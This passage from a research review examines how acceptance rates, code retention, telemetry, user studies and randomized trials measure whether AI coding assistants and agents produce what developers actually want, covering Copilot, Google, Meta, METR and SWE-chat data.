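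Liang and colleagues also had a language model sort the edits by purpose. It classified 56% as changes to what the code does, 14% as improvements to quality, 10% as customization and 9% as removal. The largest group is the most ambiguous because it includes both correcting the logic and adding new methods. Corrections mean that the suggestion was not what the developer wanted, but a developer may well add methods to a suggestion that was.

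The completions came from 20 models, and the choice of model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much of the code remained (η² = 0.002). The models may have been about equally good at producing what developers wanted, or retention may depend so heavily on the developer and the task that telling the models apart by it would take far more data. Either way, a company comparing two of these models by retention would be looking for a very small difference.

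Google has published logs for a feature called Transform Code, where a developer selects some code, describes a change and accepts or rejects the result. In *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025) recorded what developers did next in the same part of the file, if they did it within ten minutes.

| Next action | After a rejection | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 33.5% | 28.7% |
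| Deleting | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Another request | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Pasting | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cutting | 3.1% | 5.1% |

Deleting was the most common action after an acceptance, at 32.9%, which Nam and colleagues take as evidence that developers often refine the edits they accept. The figure after a rejection was 20.1%, and those must be deletions of other code, since a rejected edit leaves the file as it was. If developers delete about as much other code after an acceptance, only around 13 percentage points of the 32.9% would reflect dissatisfaction with the edit. This estimate is rough because developers may accept and reject edits on different tasks, but it suggests that much of the editing after an acceptance could be ordinary work.

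New requests are ambiguous as well, because a developer who is happy with a function may ask for documentation next. A repeated request is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction. In about 7% of roughly 100,000 requests, the developer repeated the exact wording within ten minutes for the same code.

Nam and colleagues then ran the model again on edits that had disappointed developers, a test that isn't possible with logs alone. They worked out the desired code from later versions of the file or from the developers' feedback. For example, one developer had written "simplify this", wanting more concise code with the same behaviour, but received shorter code that behaved differently. When someone who knew the desired result rewrote the prompts, the model produced equivalent code in 59.72% of these cases. So in most of them the model was capable of writing what the developer wanted, which is one of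 the two conditions for misalignment in Chen and colleagues' study of Codex.

The other condition is that the model could have inferred what the developer wanted, and a prompt based on the answer can't test that. Nam and colleagues came closer in a second experiment, using a tool that adds missing details to a prompt from the surrounding code alone. It fixed about 27% of the unsatisfactory edits in their test set. In those cases, the necessary information must have been available, either in the code or as general knowledge about programming. It is still uncertain whether the original model could have used that information without the extra step, but this result is much stronger evidence than a record that someone rejected or deleted an edit.

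### What other companies have published

Most published figures cover acceptance but not retention or later edits. One reason is that the companies that collect telemetry from their own tools choose what to release. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that researchers can use telemetry mainly where they control the deployment, as these companies do.

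*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that Meta's engineers accepted 22% of the suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, and that accepted suggestions made up 8% of the code they typed. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) describes randomized tests of longer suggestions. Multi-line suggestions were 16% of those displayed but provided 42% of the accepted characters, and the share of keystrokes that engineers saved rose from 9% to 17%. Both measures count text at the moment of acceptance, and longer suggestions have more room for errors, so retention figures would have been particularly useful here.

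Google's figures also don't measure how much of the accepted text engineers keep. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), engineers accepted 38% of completions, and AI completed 67% of the characters in their code. The second figure is the number of accepted characters divided by the total number of accepted and typed characters. If an engineer accepts a 200-character suggestion, deletes it and types 100 characters instead, the formula still gives 67%, even though none of the AI's text is left.

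*Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) logged the keystrokes of programmers using Amazon's assistant, CodeWhisperer, on set tasks. One participant accepted a complete sentence for a comment, then deleted more than half of it, leaving "Write a program tha". A product that counts acceptances would have recorded the whole sentence as a success.

*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports the largest rise in acceptance, from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months, at a company that introduced its own coding assistant in 2025. Over the same period, the number of users grew from 10 to 250 and monthly requests grew about 260-fold. The paper treats the steady rate of 35% to 38% at high volume as a sign of stable code quality. But nearly all the final users joined during those six months, and they may have had easier tasks or been readier to accept code. The study also had no control group.

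JetBrains reports that only 31% of the completions its models generate appear on the screen, and that users accept about 30% of those. Users therefore accept about 9.3% of all generated completions (0.31 × 0.30). Some completions are never shown because the developer has typed something else by the time they are ready. De Moor and colleagues conclude that in theory JetBrains could avoid generating about 90% of completions without losing any that users accept. The 30% acceptance rate covers only the completions that users were shown.

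### What else predicts acceptance

Jiang and colleagues could predict whether developers at one company would accept a suggestion without looking at the suggestion, so acceptance there was probably not mainly a judgement about the suggestion. Their model uses 12 pieces of information, none of which describes the suggestion itself, including the developer's and the project's recent acceptance rates, the usual gap between suggestions and the editor version. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right half the time, the model was right 92.2% of the time.

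Removing the editor version lowered this by 9.6 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 3.9. The company attributes the first drop to models trained on older code becoming less useful as editors and programming libraries changed. If so, the editor version partly measures how well suggestions fit, as past acceptance may, and the result doesn't prove that developers ignore what they are shown. The model was also tested on the last fifth of the same log, which covers 113 developers and 12 projects, so it may do worse on developers it has less data on. A smaller study by Al Awad and colleagues, whose model uses only behaviour in the editor, got weaker results. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model ranked the accepted one higher 73% of the time. Its best predictor was the developer's recent acceptance rate.

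Jiang and colleagues also checked how often and how much each developer had modified accepted suggestions. They expected developers who made fewer changes to be more satisfied and so accept more suggestions, but neither measure differed meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions. This agrees with the 2022 survey, in which retention and satisfaction were also only weakly related.

*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes rejections of a bad suggestion from rejections by someone who didn't want a suggestion at that moment. The second kind can be almost instant. In the pilot tests for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), rejections within 0.3 seconds were consistently "blind dismissals", too fast for anyone to have read the code. Al Awad and colleagues found that developers were less likely to accept suggestions while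 typing fast without pauses or making heavy use of the editor's help and quick-fix features.

Acceptance rates also vary with the day and time. In the 2022 data, American users of Copilot accepted 23.5% of completions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. GitHub did not change the model or the way it built prompts during that period. Ziegler and colleagues found that who was working mattered more than whether people were more relaxed at weekends. People who mostly program at weekends accept more suggestions in general, and people accept fewer when they work outside their usual hours. A product's acceptance rate could therefore rise by two points just because more hobbyists had signed up.

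Taste may explain some of the remaining variation. De Moor and colleagues examined suggestions where their models had wrongly predicted the user's response, and found that the decision was often a matter of personal preference. Acceptance can still be a sign of what a particular user wanted, but this makes it a poor guide to what the next user will want.

### What logs can't show without a comparison

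Jiang and colleagues' data show how a log can mislead. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers who had waited longer for their suggestions, and the researchers conclude that developers care more about quality than speed and recommend that companies look beyond raw speed. But accepted suggestions also tended to come from developers who received longer suggestions, which take longer to generate. The wait for an individual suggestion made no meaningful difference to whether it was accepted. When Google sped up suggestions, acceptance rose.

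The retention figures have the same problem. It is hard to say whether 46% unchanged after ten minutes is good or bad without knowing how much of their own new code developers leave unchanged for that long. Programmers constantly revise what they have just typed. Copilot's completions would be nearly as stable as human code if developers kept 50% of their own lines over the same period, but much less stable if they kept 90%. Neither the Copilot study nor the Lightspeed study reports this comparison.

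These logs also cannot show what would have happened without the suggestion. A developer who accepts and keeps a line might otherwise have typed the same line, or thought a little longer and written a better one. The records are identical in both cases, although the assistant saved time in the first and made the code worse in the second.

Randomized tests such as Meta's solve part of this problem. If similar groups of developers use two versions of an assistant at the same time, a difference in results is unlikely to come from new users or easier work. But if the test measures only acceptance, the difference could still come from the speed, length or presentation of the suggestions.

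*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models by having developers choose between their completions. Its VS Code extension shows completions from two models, one above the other in random order, and the developer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one. People are less likely to accept completions that arrive slowly, so the extension waits until both are ready to avoid favoring the faster model. In three months, 1,642 users made 11,604 choices among ten models.

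Unlike an ordinary acceptance, a choice between two completions shows which of two visible options the user preferred. The resulting ranking of models had almost no correlation (0.10 or less) with their rankings on most standard programming benchmarks, which don't involve users. It had a correlation of 0.62 with votes on programming questions in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat assistants. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the realistic mixture of users and tasks. The choice is still only relative. A developer may pick the better of two completions that both need rewriting, and the median of seven seconds between seeing the pair and choosing leaves little time to check whether they do.

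## What people are doing when they accept, and whether their work improves

Usage logs don't record what people are thinking when they accept a suggestion, so some researchers have watched people program and asked them to explain what they did. Others have run experiments to measure whether people with an assistant finish sooner or make fewer mistakes.

### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

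In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers at Microsoft as they worked with Copilot on short tasks, such as writing a simple statistical classifier. Eleven of them had never used Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a video of the session, cut into segments at every suggestion, acceptance and rejection, and labelled each segment with one of 12 states. These included verifying a suggestion and "prompt crafting", which means writing a comment or code to get a particular suggestion.

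Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code (14%). The programmers accepted 34% of the suggestions they saw, but the rate varied greatly with what they were doing.

| State | Accepted, by state just before the suggestion appeared | Accepted, by state while it was on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a suggestion | 58% | 10% |
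| Verifying a suggestion | 56% | 80% |
| Writing new code | 31% | 7% |
| Thinking about new code | 27% | 12% |
| Prompt crafting | 22% | 11% |
| Editing their own code | 17% | 7% |

The last column exaggerates the effect of the programmer's state, because some of the labels partly describe whether the suggestion was accepted. Copilot logs a rejection when someone types something different from the suggestion, so a programmer who was writing new code while a suggestion was on screen had usually rejected it. The middle column is better evidence because the state came before the suggestion, and the acceptance rate there still ranges from 17% to 58%.

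Rejections during prompt crafting can be misleading, because programmers usually end up with a suggestion they are willing to accept. Programmers accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared while they were writing a prompt. (The paper also gives a figure of 16%, which doesn't match its own table.) But 81.3% of 59 whole attempts to get something from Copilot, counted from the first prompt until the programmer moved on to other work, included an accepted suggestion. One participant wanted the position of the largest value in a table and got code that returned the value itself, so they reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion.

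In *When to Show a Suggestion*, Mozannar and colleagues used the same labels to test how much the programmer's state helps predict acceptance. A model given only the code and the suggestion was right 61.9% of the time, and one also given the state was right 83.6% of the time. They concluded that acceptance "may not simply be a property of suggestions and code context". The 61.9% is surprisingly poor, since always predicting rejection would have been right about 64% of the time for the average participant. The 83.6% is probably too high to expect from a real product, because participants chose their labels after they knew what they had accepted, and some labels nearly reveal whether they had accepted the suggestion.

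### Accepting first and checking later

One of those labels is "deferring thought", which the study defines as accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to verify it later. Participants used it 61 times, for roughly one in six acceptances.

They did this partly because Copilot showed suggestions in grey, and the editor added its usual colours only after the programmer accepted. Copilot also sometimes wrote code one line at a time. In one example, it suggested a line that called a function named `cost`, but wrote that function only in a later suggestion, so the programmer couldn't judge the first suggestion without seeing the second. These programmers reported accepting code in order to read it, while Sahoo and colleagues had only logs to support their suspicion that users of Ansible Lightspeed did the same.

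Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted with the intention of verifying them later, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The suggestions they left for later were not significantly longer, so length doesn't explain the difference.

When programmers defer checking a suggestion until after they accept it, the time before acceptance also understates how long they spend on it. For deferred suggestions, the average time between appearance and acceptance was 3.3 seconds, but this rose to 15.2 seconds when the researchers included later checking. Even when programmers verified a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again 19% of the time, which raised the average from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds. The time-cost model counts verification time only up to the next logged event, so it misses all of this later checking.

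Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommended measuring retention, for example after ten minutes, which would exclude suggestions that people accept just so they can read them, and then delete.

### Looking for a familiar shape

*Reading Between the Lines* shows when people check suggestions but gives less detail on how. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers talk through their work with Copilot in four programming languages and found two quite different ways of using it.

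In "acceleration mode", the programmer already knows what to write and wants to write it faster. They check a suggestion by "pattern matching", a quick look for expected function names or a familiar structure such as a loop. One participant immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop where they wanted a function that calls itself. Another accepted a call to `handshake()`, looked up whether the function existed, and changed the name to `do_dh_handshake()` when it didn't. This didn't seem to interrupt their work.

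In "exploration mode", the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. Participants in this mode read suggestions line by line, ran the code or looked up the documentation. They were much more willing to accept code they expected to change. One accepted a 40-line block because it was "close enough to what I want that I can modify it". Another accepted a 15-line suggestion and deleted most of it, keeping only the structure that separated the cases.

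When programmers are accelerating, they already have a line in mind, so accepting a suggestion is fairly direct evidence that it matched, at least in outline. A programmer who is exploring has no such line. They accept a suggestion because it looks worth keeping for now, and may work out what they want by editing it. This supports Ziegler and colleagues' explanation for the weak link between retention and satisfaction, which is that a suggestion can be a useful template. It also suggests that the explanation applies mainly to unfamiliar work.

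Both ways of checking can fail. A quick look at the shape of the code can miss a wrong comparison, such as `>` for `>=`, because the line looks almost the same. People who are exploring may lack the knowledge to check properly. Some participants looked through several suggestions and trusted a function because it appeared in all of them, although Copilot may have repeated the same mistake. One participant never finished because Copilot's code opened a file in a mode that didn't allow writing, and they couldn't find the error.

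The reasons people give for later edits are just as mixed. Tan, Long and colleagues (2024), in *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, interviewed 27 students straight after they had used one of three assistants, and showed them clips of their own sessions to help them remember. The students modified suggested code mainly because its output was in the wrong format, its logic was flawed or its style didn't match the rest of the code. Flawed logic is a clear failure to do what the user wanted, but the assistant often could not have known the required output format, because it was in the task description and not in the code.

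### Deliberate errors as a test of attention

Observers can see whether someone pauses over a suggestion, but it is harder to tell whether they would notice a mistake. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, researchers at Temple University tested this by planting mistakes. They gave 55 first-year programming students an hour to solve a standard Java exercise with an assistant that suggested one line at a time. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 3, and the researchers had it occasionally suggest something that didn't fit, such as `count--` when the student needed `count++`. The students didn't know about these attention checks.

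The researchers also divided acceptance into finer categories than most products do. The averages per student were as follows.

| What the student did | Average number |
|---|---|
| Pressed Tab and left the suggestion alone | 17.1 |
| Pressed Tab and modified it at once | 17.7 |
| Pressed Tab and deleted it at once | 0.6 |
| Typed out the suggestion by hand ("slow accept") | 1.3 |
| Ignored it | 36.3 |

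Based on these averages, counting every press of Tab as an acceptance would give a rate of about 48%. The researchers counted a suggestion as accepted only if the student left it unchanged after pressing Tab or typed it out, which gives about 25%. Students immediately modified half of the suggestions they took with Tab. Individual students varied widely around these averages, and a few heavy users probably account for much of the total.

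A log of keypresses would normally miss slow acceptances, in which a student types out the suggested line. The student may be copying the line, perhaps to read it carefully, or may have been about to write it anyway. Students modified 53 of the 71 slowly accepted lines (75%) as soon as they had finished typing them. So even typing out a suggestion character by character usually did not mean that the student wanted that exact line.

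Students who more often accepted suggestions with Tab and left them unmodified also tended to fail more of the attention checks (a correlation of 0.73). Some correlation is expected, because a student fails a check by accepting a wrong suggestion, so anyone who accepts nearly everything will fail nearly every check. The result confirms that some students with high acceptance rates were accepting wrong suggestions along with right ones, like the careless users in the Bayes' rule example. A correlation near zero would have meant that students who accepted many suggestions were good at picking out the errors.

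The checks also can't distinguish carelessness from checking later. A student who accepted `count--` and fixed it immediately passed the checks, but one who accepted it, finished the loop and then fixed it failed. This may be one reason why failing the checks was only weakly related to how many tests the finished program passed (−0.17). The relationship was even weaker for the unmodified Tab rate (−0.10). Because the study used only one exercise, and most programs either passed every test or did badly, it had little chance of detecting a modest effect on performance.

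### Suggestions that people dismiss unread

Attention matters for rejections too. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* describes a test of whether an assistant does better if it waits for a pause in typing. Nine experienced developers used the assistant for about two months and saw 7,717 suggestions. In the first phase, the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke. In the second, it waited between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, with the delay set for each day. In the third, the delay changed with the developer's recent acceptance rate and whether they seemed to be writing code or debugging.

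| Phase | Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Rejected within 0.3 seconds, as a share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

These blind rejections almost disappeared once the assistant waited, but that explains very little of the rise in acceptance. Without the 453 blind rejections, the acceptance rate in the first phase would still have been only 5.3% (267 of 5,007 suggestions). Most of the remaining rejections may also have had little to do with the quality of the code. A developer who types a ten-letter word can trigger ten suggestions, and even if they want one, the other nine count as rejections. Waiting for a pause removes most of these extra rejections.

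The study ran its phases one after another without a control group, so changes in the developers' work or their familiarity with the tool may also have affected acceptance. Still, the study mainly changed the timing of suggestions, and acceptance nearly quadrupled. Treating 4.9% as the share of suggestions that matched what developers wanted would have badly underestimated the assistant.

### Does acceptance follow performance?

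These studies all show that acceptance depends on much more than whether a suggestion is right. Acceptance could still be a useful measure if people who accepted more also got more done. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 participants, mostly computer science students, who had 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to inline completions, a chat assistant or no AI. Those with AI used one of seven models, ranging from a small version of Meta's CodeLlama to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

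In this experiment, the researchers knew what each participant was trying to produce, which ordinary logs don't record. The task description appeared on the participant's screen but not in the model's input, unless the participant typed it in. It stood in for a real user's intention, which the model has to infer. Hidden tests then checked whether the finished code met the description.

Participants who used models with higher scores on standard programming benchmarks generally finished tasks faster, although a large gap in benchmark scores didn't always mean a large gap in time. Acceptance rates, and how often people copied code from the chat, tracked how helpful participants thought the assistant was, but did not reliably track how well they performed. In GitHub's survey, acceptance rate likewise correlated modestly with how productive people felt.

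The result is a serious problem for anyone who uses acceptance to measure productivity, but it is weaker evidence against using acceptance to measure whether suggestions match what people want. A suggestion can be exactly what someone wanted and save them only two seconds, and a participant can accept ten lines that each match their plan when the plan is wrong. The completion group also had only three models, which is very few for testing whether models with higher acceptance rates helped most.

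Benchmark scores predicted people's performance in RealHumanEval better than the results of Copilot Arena might suggest. In Copilot Arena, developers' choices between completions had almost no correlation with most standard benchmarks. Both findings can be true if people's choices and their performance depend on different things. But RealHumanEval took some of its tasks from a benchmark, which may have helped benchmark scores predict its results.

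People can also be wrong about the quality of what they accept. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave participants security-related programming tasks and gave some of them an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities. The participants presumably wanted secure code, so those who accepted an insecure suggestion had failed to notice the flaw and did not get what they wanted.

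### Speed on developers' own projects

Students doing set exercises may behave differently from professionals who have to keep working with the result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers working on their own projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

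The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before the tasks, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Cursor's records were available for 13 of the developers, who accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, all of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this comes to about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning and five of waiting. The extra 19 minutes isn't simply the sum of these, because the developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information.

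Careful checking makes an acceptance better evidence that the code was what the developer wanted, but it takes time. Acceptance logs don't record that time, or the time developers spend on suggestions they end up rejecting. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing all the changes and writing the code by hand, and a log might show only a few rejections for that hour.

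Becker and colleagues did not report whether the developers who accepted more code were faster or slower, so the trial doesn't test whether acceptance rate predicts speed. But developers in the trial accepted more than a third of the AI's code and said it was saving them a fifth of their time, while their work was actually taking longer. A high acceptance rate and satisfied users therefore don't establish that an assistant saves time.

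But developers want more than speed. Some participants said working with AI took less effort, and a developer who finishes in 70 minutes instead of 60 but is less tired may have got exactly what they wanted. The trial is better evidence of how the tools affected productivity than of whether the output matched the developers' intentions.

Some of the mismatches it found come from missing information. One developer explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of an odd case in the project's data, which the model had no information about. As with the age check in a project whose policy isn't written down, we can tell little from this mismatch about whether the model would have followed the developer's wishes if it had been given the missing information.

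### Later trials and what they can measure

A trial at Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Google engineers were working on an assigned task, while METR's developers were working on their own projects, which they knew extremely well. Within the METR trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.

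METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The results below are from a February 2026 update (METR, 2026). A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
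| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates suggest. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half their tasks. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI was expected to help most. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have discouraged people from taking part.

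The first trial probably had a milder version of this problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also warned that citing the result even a few months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. METR's update supports this warning. The 19% slowdown is now a historical result about early-2025 tools, as is the finding that more than half of the developers often had to make major changes to AI code.

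Coding agents have made task time harder to measure. Some developers in the second trial worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others said they attempted different tasks with AI, or produced more tests and documentation.

METR has since turned to other methods, including a survey about how much AI increased the speed and value of people's work around March 2026. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful". The main flaw is that people have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities, as did the developers who thought they were 20% faster. METR also considers data from widespread real-world use, which would include telemetry. Such data are plentiful and cheap, but they also have selection effects, because people choose when to use AI and what to use it for.

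### Better models, similar habits

The findings about how people check suggestions may hold for longer than those about speed, because they depend less on the model's quality. This is clearest in the attention checks, where researchers planted errors that a better model would not have removed, and students still let some through. Deferred checking is less certain to continue in the same form. Programmers accepted code before checking it partly because grey text was hard to read and suggestions arrived one line at a time, and a different interface could change both.

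If models improve while people's habits stay much the same, acceptances and rejections will change in meaning. The careless users from the Bayes' rule example accept 70% of the suggestions that match what they want and 30% of those that don't. When 30% of suggestions matched, half of the ones they accepted were unwanted. If a better model matches 90% of the time, these users will accept 630 matches and 30 mismatches out of 1,000 suggestions, so only about 5% of the ones they accept will be unwanted.

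That is a large improvement, but the company learns very little from an acceptance, which raises the chance of a match only from 90% to 95%. The same users turn down 270 matches and 70 mismatches, so almost four out of five rejected suggestions were what they wanted. A company that treated each rejection as a mistake by the model would now be wrong most of the time. The 30 accepted mismatches would be hard to find, because they are mixed in with more than 20 times as many good suggestions and the log records them all the same way.

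## Records of coding agent sessions

Users accept or reject the few lines of an inline completion before they enter the file, but they usually decide on a coding agent's work later, and on much more code. Someone who asks for an age check on every page of a shop's website might get changes to a dozen files, try the site in a browser, tell the agent that two pages are wrong, and commit the second version. By then the agent has rewritten part of its own work, and the user may have read very little of the agent's code.

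The record of a coding agent session can show which actions the user approved, what they wrote back to the agent and which lines they committed. As agents ask for permission less often, committing code has become the main way users accept an agent's work.

### Approving actions one by one

Approvals are weak evidence of what a user wanted, partly because many people stop giving them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong.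 But people who trust the agent from the start may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions, which would explain part of the pattern.

Users who do approve each action may not check it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement from August 2026, describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, an automatic check that caught 89% of the same commands. In a commentary with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted independent confirmation of some of the announcement's other safety claims but agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real". According to the vendor blog Hyrax, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous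 commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of all permission requests. If the testers approved harmless commands at that rate, they were only 1.12 times as likely to approve a harmless command as a dangerous one (97% versus 86.4%), so their approvals were almost no evidence of whether a command was harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission requests. A plan describes the whole task in words, so a rejected plan is better evidence of what the user wanted than a refused command is.

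Since auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans, software has made many decisions that users used to make, so there are fewer human approvals to study.

### How much of an agent's code people commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset that links agent sessions to commits. Developers take part by installing an open-source tool from the company Entire, which saves their sessions alongside their code. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from 589 users in 707 projects. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

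To work out who wrote each committed line, Baumann and colleagues take the files as they were before the agent acted, replay the agent's edits in order, and label every line it adds. Then they compare the result with the version the user committed. The comparison is by line, so if a developer changes `>` to `>=` in a line the agent wrote, that line no longer counts as the agent's. Under Copilot's 2022 measure, it would have counted as mostly unchanged.

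They calculate two rates from these labels:

- coding efficiency = agent lines committed ÷ all lines the agent wrote
- session survival rate = agent lines committed ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the session survival rate was 65.4%. The paper calls the second the "code survival rate", but it covers only the time up to the commit, not how long merged code lasts. The two rates differ because agents replace some of their own lines. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, 40 of which use the wrong library. Either the user complains and the agent replaces the 40 lines, or the user replaces them by hand. In both cases, the user then deletes ten other lines and commits the rest.

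| | Agent replaces the 40 lines | User replaces the 40 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the agent wrote | 140 | 100 |
| Agent lines when it finished | 100 | 100 |
| Agent lines committed | 90 | 50 |
| Coding efficiency | 64% | 50% |
| Session survival rate | 90% | 50% |

The agent made the same mistake both times, but its session survival rate is 40 points higher if the user has it fix the mistake. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user objects, so the session survival rate leaves out many of the lines that users disliked most. Coding efficiency includes those lines, but it also counts some harmless rewriting as waste, such as adding a few lines to trace a bug and then removing them. Cursor uses a similar measure called "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's proposed changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Like coding efficiency,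 it falls when the agent has to repair its own work.

The breakdown below covers all the code that agents wrote, except in sessions where people wrote everything they committed. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. "Collaborative" sessions are those between these two groups. The paper's table has no figure for lines overwritten by the user, so that column is 100% minus the others.

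| Sessions | Committed | Overwritten by the agent | Overwritten by the user | Deleted by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.4% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 29.8% |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 31.7% |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 26.7% |

Users deleted about 11 times as many lines as they overwrote. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern for completions, which developers tended to keep almost whole or remove. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had survived in another form, such as being moved to a different file and rewritten. In 92 of them, the code did not reappear in any form. Users may delete code because the agent misunderstood the request, or because seeing the result made them want something else.

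The figures probably overstate how well the agents perform. If a user abandons a session's work entirely, the tool never publishes the session, so the worst failures are missing. The breakdown also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits. About 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own project, and everyone in the dataset works in public and chose to share their logs. Results may be quite different for private company code.

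Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first release of the dataset, in April 2026, and 15 points higher by September. Agents may have improved in that time, but the number of projects had also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%. Any of these changes could explain the rise.

Retention also misses much of what people use agents for. In 25% of sessions, the user wrote all the committed code, so an agent that found a bug or explained an unfamiliar file left no lines to retain. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2% of prompts), while requests for new code made up 12.1%.

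### Why users object so often in successful sessions

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after it finished on another 45.7% (50.2% in total), with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Yet a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

One of the two figures counts prompts, and the other counts whole sessions, which average about 13 prompts each. A developer can correct an agent several times in one session and still end up with what they wanted. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but is particular about how the agent reaches it.

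Their definition of pushback is also broad enough to include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", which may follow work that matched the original request. Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

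The success ratings are also lenient, since a session can score between 50 and 69 with a known defect or an important part of the work unfinished. The model was told to treat commits as a strong positive sign and to look for signs of satisfaction or frustration, so its ratings are not independent of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Two human raters agreed only moderately when they scored sessions (an intraclass correlation of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement). The average score was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if missing sessions, all abandoned and scored zero, made up 20% of the total.

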